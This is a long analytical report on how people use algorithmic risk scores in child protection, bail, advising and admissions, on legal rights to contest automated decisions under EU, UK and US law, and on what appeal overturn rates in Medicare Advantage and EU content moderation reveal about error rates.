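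### A risk score for child-protection teams

In the Colorado county studied by Grimon and Mills, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of child abuse and neglect. They read the allegation, look up the family's history and decide together whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30 percent of reports.

The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of removal to foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1 and 48 percent at a score of 20. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation. The team already had access to most of the information behind the score, which condensed it into one number.

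Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomised 4,681 children, who appeared on 2,832 reports, by household. Teams could see the score for only one half, and children who were reported again stayed in their original group. Managers encouraged the teams to use the score but did not require it. According to their notes, the teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which it was available.

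Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They started counting visits 30 days after the first report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an existing problem.

| Hospital outcome | Change with the score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury admissions | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
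| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |
| All six combined | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Injury admissions fell from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but no single outcome, including this one, has a p-value below the threshold. The p-value for the combined index is narrowly below it. Grimon and Mills named the index's six parts before the trial but not the formula for combining them. With a simpler count of hospital visits, the p-value is 0.100.

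All six outcomes moved in the same direction, which is reassuring. Temporary faults hid the score from the teams for 11 percent of the children who should have had one, and these children did about as well as the group without scores. The evidence that the score protected children is therefore fairly good, but it needs confirmation from another county.

### How the score changed decisions

The teams did not investigate more families when they had the score. More surprisingly, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Another visit might have achieved little, because many of those children already had open cases and investigators had visited 30 percent of the highest-scoring ones within the previous year.

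Instead, the teams seem to have chosen better on other grounds. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the team had seen the score, though this difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 0.1 level.

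Randomisation gave both groups about the same risk at the start, so choosing families better would not have reduced total harm if investigations made no difference. The fall in total harm therefore suggests that investigations protect children, and that they protect more children when teams visit the right families.

When teams had the score, their notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family, and 4 points more likely to use words such as "prior" and "new". Grimon and Mills think the score directed attention to how a family's situation had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The number itself may have mattered less than the reminder to think about family history. A further trial could test this by giving some teams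 a reminder without a score.

The score also seems to have reduced one racial disparity. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they worked without the score, but at similar rates when they had it. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount.

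### Comparing the teams with the algorithm alone

The randomised trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. To show complementarity, Grimon and Mills also had to compare the teams with the algorithm deciding alone. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out an algorithm-only group in the trial, so they estimated its results in two ways.

One calculation estimates how well the algorithm could have done if it had chosen all the investigations. The hospital records show what happened to each child after the team's decision, but not what would have happened after the opposite decision. For example, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped a child whom the algorithm would have chosen but the team left alone. The calculation therefore gives only a range within which the algorithm's result should lie.

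The other calculation tests whether teams should have relied somewhat more on the score. For example, the county could have required an investigation above a certain score. This policy is more realistic than full automation, and its effect depends only on the cases where it would have changed the team's decision.

Grimon and Mills conclude that, in both comparisons, teams with the score probably prevented harm and limited disparities better than decisions based on the algorithm alone. They also claim, without the "probably", that people and the algorithm together outperformed either on its own. The more cautious wording is better, because the comparison with the algorithm alone depends on assumptions about decisions that nobody made.

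The algorithm was also a weak comparison because its inputs did not include the allegation. It could give a low score to a child with no history of contact with the agency but a clear report of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. An algorithm that used the allegation might do much better alone. The trial supports giving teams this score and leaving the decision to them, but it does not show that people would add as much to a more capable system.

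### Wrong scores and racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool earlier. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how the county's hotline staff used it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was a wrong estimate of risk, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

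Staff could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. This alone does not show that they improved on the algorithm, because the result also depends on how much good advice they rejected, as in the example with 1,000 scans. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, and following it may not be the right decision for the child.

Two years later, Cheng and colleagues examined racial disparities in the same county's decisions. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 percent.

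This comparison is also limited because the larger gap comes from a rule that the county did not use. A smaller gap does not prove that children were better off, since staff could have narrowed it by sparing families needless investigations or by leaving children in danger. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate measure of harm, such as the hospital records in Colorado. Grimon and Mills note that earlier before-and-after studies of such tools also found smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare.

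People and algorithms can each correct the other's disparities. In Allegheny County, staff reduced a gap that the algorithm would have widened. In Colorado, the score appears to have reduced excessive investigation of low-scoring Black children, while the teams limited the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that the algorithm alone would have caused. Kentucky's judges, however, increased racial disparities through their use of discretion. An agency therefore has to measure its own decisions with and without the tool instead of assuming that either people or software will be fairer.

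### College advisers and admissions officers

At Georgia State University, software alerted advisers to students at risk of falling behind, and the advisers decided how to help. A randomised trial of students who entered in 2016 compared 520 in this programme with 517 who had standard advising. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 percent higher. Georgia State was the only one of 11 institutions in the wider trial to find significant benefits.

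The programme also included specially trained advisers and regular reviews of each student's degree plan, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the software. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for the advisers' contribution in the records of 5,269 meetings. For each meeting, the advisers had ticked what they did on a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a course schedule or suggesting career counselling.

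The analysis tested whether students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, but received different help, later had different results. If they did, the adviser may have known something that wasn't in the data. Five types of action passed this test, making up about two-thirds of all the advisers' actions. The advisers' comments mention plausible sources of such knowledge, including money troubles and career plans.

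Schechtman and colleagues call these actions only "plausibly" expert, and they prove that observational data alone cannot settle whether the advisers' choices were expert. For example, advisers might recommend counselling to students who later drop out more often than others with the same records. The advisers may have spotted a hidden problem, but the counselling may still have done no good. An action assigned at random could also change students' results and pass the test without any insight from the adviser. Schechtman and colleagues also lacked the software's past risk predictions, so they could not identify which actions departed from its advice.

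The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues concerns a different risk, that staff pass on a model's arbitrary features to the people they judge. The university's two models used the same kinds of information but were trained on slightly different past data, and they placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Yet an applicant's chance of admission did not meaningfully depend on which model's score the officer saw.

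The officers used the score as one piece of information among many, and the university set no cutoff for automatic admission or rejection. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but they would have been equally protected if officers had ignored the score altogether. Every application came with a score, so the experiment cannot show whether having one improved decisions. To find out whether the software is worth keeping, a university would have to withhold the score for a random share of applications.

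### Why the results differ between settings

The studies differ in what they compared and in how they measured success.

| Setting | Comparison | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bail, US city | Algorithm alone, estimated | Misconduct, which the algorithm predicted | 90% of judges worse |
| Child protection, Colorado | Teams without the score, randomised | Hospital visits, which the algorithm did not predict | Less harm with the score |
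| Advising, Georgia State | Standard advising, randomised | Grades, credits and graduation | Better results for the whole programme |
| College admissions | Score from another model, randomised | Admission | No meaningful difference |

Much of the apparent conflict between the findings on judges and social workers arises because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues did not test judges without an algorithm, so the judges may have decided better with its advice than they would have without it. The randomised part of the Colorado trial compared social workers with and without an algorithm, and its result is evidence that the algorithm improved their decisions. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people using AI typically did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

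The measure of success also favoured the algorithm in the bail study and the people in the Colorado study. Angelova and colleagues scored judges on defendants' misconduct, which is what the bail algorithm predicted. Grimon and Mills scored decisions on hospital visits, although the child-protection algorithm predicted removal to foster care. A fairer comparison in Colorado would use an algorithm built to predict serious injury or, better still, which children an investigation would help.

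Aims beyond reducing risk explain less of the judges' poor performance, because the law in their city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. High-skill judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities. Other aims matter more in sentencing, where judges may consider more than risk. Lee and colleagues describe a study in Virginia in which judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. A measure based only on reoffending would count that leniency as an error.

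Private information probably matters, but having it is not enough. The social workers knew the current allegation, which was often decisive. The bail judges had less to add because they usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. High-skill and low-skill judges had the same kind of report, but only the high-skill judges used it well.

Group discussion may have helped the Colorado teams, since a colleague can challenge a weak reason for ignoring the score. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced disparities more in larger teams. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, and no one made these decisions alone, so the trial cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the score. A court or agency could test the effect of discussion directly by sending a random share of proposed overrides to a second person.

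Limiting overrides to the better judges would be hard. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to show reliably how well an individual judge performs, even with more than three years of data. They suggest giving judges regular feedback on the released defendants who committed misconduct. That could help judges learn which facts matter, but it would leave out their needless detentions and so could make them stricter. A court should therefore also tell them how many similar defendants other judges released without any misconduct.

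## Legal rights and information needed to contest a decision

Judges and social workers can override a score, but defendants and families can only contest the decision. Their chances of success depend on their legal rights and on whether the information they receive lets them find a mistake.

### The steps of a contest

If a bank refuses a loan after software has scored the application, the applicant needs seven things to get the refusal changed. The challenge can fail if any one of them is missing.

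| Step | What the applicant needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | To know about the decision, the software's part in it and the right to contest | The letter mentions only the refusal |
| Reasons | An explanation specific enough to answer | The bank cites "insufficient creditworthiness" |
| Data | The record that the software used | The company claims a trade secret |
| Channel | Somewhere to send the challenge | The bank and the scoring company each refer the applicant to the other |
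| Reviewer | Someone impartial who can see the record and change the result | The reviewer sees only the score |
| Deadline | A date by which the reviewer must answer | Silence counts as a refusal |
| Remedy | A corrected decision and repair of the harm | The bank corrects the record but does not reconsider the loan |

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sets out most of these requirements as parts of "a credible second look". He adds that a company should not be able to choose which appeals its reviewers may hear, and that reviewers may need material about the whole model as well as the individual file. He warns that appeals can become a performance that never changes anything.

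Abiri also wants organisations to publish their appeals, the results and any rule changes that follow. Otherwise, an applicant who discovers a faulty data feed may get a loan while the bank keeps refusing everyone else with the same fault in their records.

### One refused loan and two true explanations

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong, whereas recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different result next time. Companies can support recourse with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the applicant's data that would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

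This may not help the applicant contest a refusal. Suppose the bank lends only when income minus half of existing debt is at least $39,000. The applicant earns $40,000, and the bank's record shows a debt of $12,000. The bank refuses because $40,000 − $6,000 = $34,000. It truthfully tells the applicant, "You would have qualified with $5,000 more income."

But the applicant paid off the debt last year. With the correct record, the result would be $40,000 and the bank would have approved the loan. The explanation omits this, so the applicant might look for a better-paid job when a copy of the repayment receipt would have been enough.

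The bank could have explained the same refusal just as truthfully by saying, "You would have qualified with $10,000 less debt." An applicant with no debt would then see at once that the record was wrong, which the first explanation does not reveal. The bank does not know about the error, so it cannot know which explanation will expose it. For such cases, Huang and Grote therefore recommend the simpler safeguard of showing applicants their data and asking them to confirm it.

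An applicant who seeks recourse accepts a bank's refusal as valid and wants practical advice, while one who contests it suspects a mistake, which the bank may prefer not to reveal. Advice on recourse has to concern things people can change, such as savings, but evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't, such as race or age.

### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. This is sensible because an applicant can seldom prove an error before someone with access to the full record has looked for it.

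Counterfactual explanations can meet this standard in some discrimination cases. A rejected job candidate has good reason to demand a review if the explanation shows that he would have been offered an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged. Other cases require more information, such as that of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who challenged employers' use of personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have had to link the result to his condition and show that the condition did not affect his work.

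Many explanations can be true of one decision, so it is difficult to get the right one. An employer could tell the rejected candidate that another year of experience would have been enough and leave out that being white would also have been enough. Checking each protected characteristic separately may not solve this. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Even five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations to check.

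Some errors also take specialist knowledge to recognise. In an example by Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain less iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. He can use an explanation of the prediction only if he understands how his diet, iron and the disorder are related.

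Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and earlier contested decisions. The limit is needed because, with unlimited questions, someone might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The proposal would cost more than an automatic letter, and people might use the answers to game the system. The case workers seem more valuable than the questions, since people who don't know what to ask would gain little without help.

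Their analysis covers fully automated decisions. In most decision-support systems a person has the final say, which makes the decision harder to contest. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know both how the software calculated the score and how the loan officer used it, since an officer can misuse an accurate score or correct for an inaccurate one.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

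Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. Because a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake in the fullest sense. But the bank cannot know in advance who will repay, so it lends when the estimated chance of repayment exceeds a threshold. A refusal is a mistake in a narrower sense if the applicant's true chance of repayment, given the correct facts, exceeds that threshold.

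They prove that standard explanations, even combined with sound common sense, are not enough to establish either kind of mistake. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the bank would have accepted an almost identical applicant. If the two deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the wrong one could be the acceptance. Another common method, LIME, estimates how each fact pushes the score up or down for similar applicants. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but perhaps not about this one.

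Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better kinds of evidence.

One ground for contesting a decision is wrong data. If an applicant proves that a debt on file no longer exists, and the bank's own model approves the corrected application, the bank can defend its refusal only by questioning the model.

Another is new evidence that the model did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better job. If software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the model makes the best possible use of it. In practice, the bank's model has no place to enter the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

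The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank trains 100 models, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 accept. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong, so at least 40 models misjudge this applicant. The two university admissions models described earlier disagreed in this way about many applicants.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat all three as possible grounds for reversal, but disagreement between models is the weakest. A 60–40 split shows that the case is close, but not that the refusal was wrong, so it is a better reason for a review than for automatically granting the loan. Wrong data is the most practical ground, because applicants can check their data without understanding the model.

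The two papers agree that an explanation alone is not enough, but they cover different complaints. Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own aim of predicting repayment and deliberately set ethical objections aside. If race helped to predict repayment, a model that used it could be correct in their sense and still discriminate unlawfully, a complaint that Huang and Grote's approach does cover.

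### Contestability as part of the whole design

Alfrink and colleagues took a much broader view in *Contestable AI by design* (2023). In the definition that Huang and Grote quote, contestability protects people from "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust" decisions by making human intervention possible. Designers then have to plan for challenges to decisions from the start, including what the system records, who can intervene and how outsiders can examine the system.

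Huang and Grote prefer their narrower definition because justifying a model's use on a whole population takes different information from challenging one decision. The public needs evidence that experts have tested the model, while the refused applicant needs the record of the debt.

That distinction is useful, but the broader view addresses problems that individual contests cannot. A single applicant has no way to discover that a bank wrongly refuses one group more often than another. Design also determines whether an applicant can contest a decision at all, because a right of access cannot recover the data and model version behind a decision if the bank did not store them.

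### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal right to contest a decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

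The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends and argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that she could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one if it had not made the decision,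 and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges noted a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by separating the scoring from the final decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, they also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they do not invoke it.

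Under the ruling, a score's actual influence matters more than who formally signs the refusal, so override records could become legal evidence. A bank whose staff almost never lend to people with low scores would struggle to show that its staff make the decisions. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal in this case, whether German law allowed such scoring and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's conditions.

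### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing. The company also told her that certain social and demographic data had been "given equal weighting", but this did not explain the result.

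CK won at almost every stage and still got no explanation. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide one. The company appealed, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the law. That judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing more. CK went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company owed her. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the judgment she was trying to enforce. In all that time, nobody had made the company comply by a deadline.

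The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how a company reached an automated decision about them. This right is mainly meant to let them express their view and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must also explain any discrepancy between the result it reported and the one it used, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

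A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The court also suggested that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation has the weakness shown by the refused loan. Telling the applicant "You would have qualified with $5,000 more income" might satisfy the court's suggestion without revealing the false debt. The duty to reveal which data the company used is more useful to someone who wants to contest a decision.

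Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence they describe. The case is strong for personal data, which people have a right to see and correct, and reasonable for new evidence, since people have a right to express their view. It is weaker for disagreement between models, because Freiesleben and colleagues infer that right from the duty to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors, and the CJEU has not required companies to train extra models.

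### Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The article protects applicants only indirectly, because it gives them no right to demand a review.

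Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. It does not include a right to have the decision changed.

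These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind a bank's supplier. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk category. Until December 2027, a refused applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR.

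### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. People must still receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The change shifts protection from before the decision to after it, so people rely more on being able to contest decisions effectively. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by having someone approve the software's decision without reviewing it.

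US law gives people no general right to contest automated decisions. But federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and people can dispute errors in their credit reports. The applicant with the false debt might therefore have a fairly good chance of contesting the refusal there, at least if the error came from a credit report.

States have begun to add broader rules. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions let people opt out of automation for significant decisions in areas such as housing and employment. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Few other rules specify what power the reviewer must have.

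California's September 2026 law covers dismissals decided by AI alone, which raises the same problem as the word "solely" in Article 22. Employers and courts will have to decide how much a manager must do before a dismissal counts as the manager's own decision.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included most of what people need to contest an adverse decision: the principal reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its terms, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model for a contest procedure than as a guide to current rights in Colorado.

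### The dispute over mandatory human oversight

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Worse, the requirement can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the system, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the software or the company that built it.

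Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

The experiments on wrong advice and the study of bail judges support his doubts about routine oversight, but reviewing a contested decision differs from watching every decision. A reviewer handles fewer cases, knows that someone disputes the result and may receive evidence the software never had. The applicant's repayment receipt makes the bank's error easy to see, whereas an employee checking hundreds of scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

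This reply holds only if reviewers have enough time, evidence and authority. A bail judge with less than five minutes for a hearing lacks the time, and a loan officer who sees only the score lacks the evidence. Authority depends partly on independence. Abiri cites research on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board has made those decisions more transparent, but its dependence on Meta can limit its access to data and the effect of its rulings.

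Even excellent reviewers help only the people who contest a decision, so they can't make up for a system that wrongly refuses thousands who never complain. Green is therefore still right to demand evidence before a system is adopted, and agencies could also require evidence that the review itself works. The hidden test cases suggested for breast screening would work here too, using decisions with known errors instead of known cancers. If reviewers missed most of the errors, the agency could no longer cite human review as a reason to trust its software.

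## Appeal records, failed systems and the views of affected people

Many organisations publish the overturn rate for their appeals, but this rate can differ greatly from the error rate.

### What an overturn rate can show

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and reviewers overturn 80 of those. If the reviewers are right, 80 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 20 were correct, but nobody has checked the other 900. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 8 percent, if all 900 were correct, to 98 percent, if none were.

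More generally, let p be the share of refusals that people appeal and r the overturn rate. The share of refusals that were wrong is then at least pr and at most

1 − p(1 − r).

The distance between the two limits is 1 − p, whatever the overturn rate. With few appeals, the range is always wide.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on online content moderation, argues that appeals give a poor estimate of the number of errors but a useful lower limit. The estimate would be reliable only if people who appeal resembled people who don't, whereas the lower limit holds either way, because unchecked cases can only add to the errors already found.

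Comparing overturn rates is risky for the same reason. Suppose the insurer makes appealing harder, so only the 40 patients with the strongest cases still appeal, and 38 of them win. The overturn rate rises from 80 to 95 percent, but the number of corrected refusals falls from 80 to 38.

Both limits also depend on the reviewers. As *Accounting for Trust and Safety* notes, a platform's reviewers share its policy, training and tools, so a reversal is a concession by the platform rather than independent proof of an error. Reviewers who apply the same faulty rule as the original decision will uphold its mistakes. Reviewers may also reverse a refusal because the patient has sent a missing document, even though the refusal was reasonable on the evidence then available.

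A random audit of the unappealed cases would narrow the range considerably. Suppose the insurer draws 100 of the 900 at random and reviewers find 15 were wrong. The best estimate for all 900 is then 135 errors. Adding the 80 from the appeals gives 215, or 21.5 percent of all refusals. The sample's margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the range shrinks from 8 to 98 percent to roughly 15 to 28 percent. The insurer could also audit a sample of approvals, since patients have no reason to appeal when a treatment is wrongly approved.

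### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They require prior authorisation for many services, meaning the insurer must agree in advance that the treatment is necessary. Some insurers use AI to review authorisation requests.

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 380,000 of those.

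*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for one costly service, admission to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate. The bottom row, also from KFF, is for the government's own plan, which requires authorisation for far fewer services.

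| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials known to have been changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

If the reversals were right, between 9 and 98 percent of the Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were wrong. For nursing facilities, the range is 17 to 99 percent. These figures justify concern about the denials nobody appealed, but do not show how many of those were wrong.

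In an earlier audit, published in 2022, HHS OIG estimated that 13 percent of the authorisation requests denied by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. It based the estimate on 250 of these denials, chosen at random within groups. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases.

In the same year, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials and insurers overturned more than 80 percent of those, so at least 6 percent of all denials needed changing. The audit found about twice that share. Treating the overturn rate as the error rate would therefore have overstated errors about sixfold. The audit covers a single week seven years ago, so it is better evidence of how misleading appeal records can be than of how often insurers make mistakes today.

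The latest figures are for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. These averages weight insurers by enrolment and leave out urgent requests, so the change from 80.7 to 67 percent does not show a trend. Insurers were required to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so nobody can work out from them what share of all denials insurers overturned. An insurer that reports overturning 0 percent may have received no appeals.

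The overturn rate was lower in two other types of insurance, at 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Two possible reasons are better initial decisions and differences in the appeal procedure. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. HHS OIG thinks this may encourage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully.

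None of these figures isolates decisions made with AI. In the nursing-facility report, NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, denied 14 percent of requests, while insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers overturned 97 percent of NaviHealth's denials that were appealed. HHS OIG treats these results as a reason to question the training and oversight of contractors and does not attribute any of the difference to software.

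A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. These counts would help, but insurers may give the software different cases from the ones they give to staff. To compare software and staff decisions, an auditor would need random samples of similar requests handled by each.

### Appeals against content moderation in the EU

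The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform about a moderation decision, such as the removal of a post, and then take the dispute to an out-of-court body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' official reports that they wholly or partly reversed 39.1 percent of 45.3 million decided complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46.2 percent at TikTok, 9.6 percent at YouTube and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate", but this is an overstatement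 because the rate leaves out everyone who did not complain.

A bound can still be used to test a company's claims, as in TikTok's case. Its 46.2 percent amounts to about 7.1 million reversals. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, find that TikTok reported 258.7 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions in the same six months. If every reversal concerned one of these actions, TikTok reversed at least 2.8 percent of them. Yet it reported a precision of 97.6 percent for its automated moderation, meaning that only 2.4 percent of the content the software flagged was acceptable.

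The two figures could both be correct, because some of the reversed decisions were probably made by staff, some dated from before July, and others may have been refusals to remove a post that another user had reported. But a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to reconcile them, perhaps starting with the number of actions. The EU's public database of moderation decisions contains only 169.2 million for TikTok, and using that number would raise the minimum to 4.2 percent.

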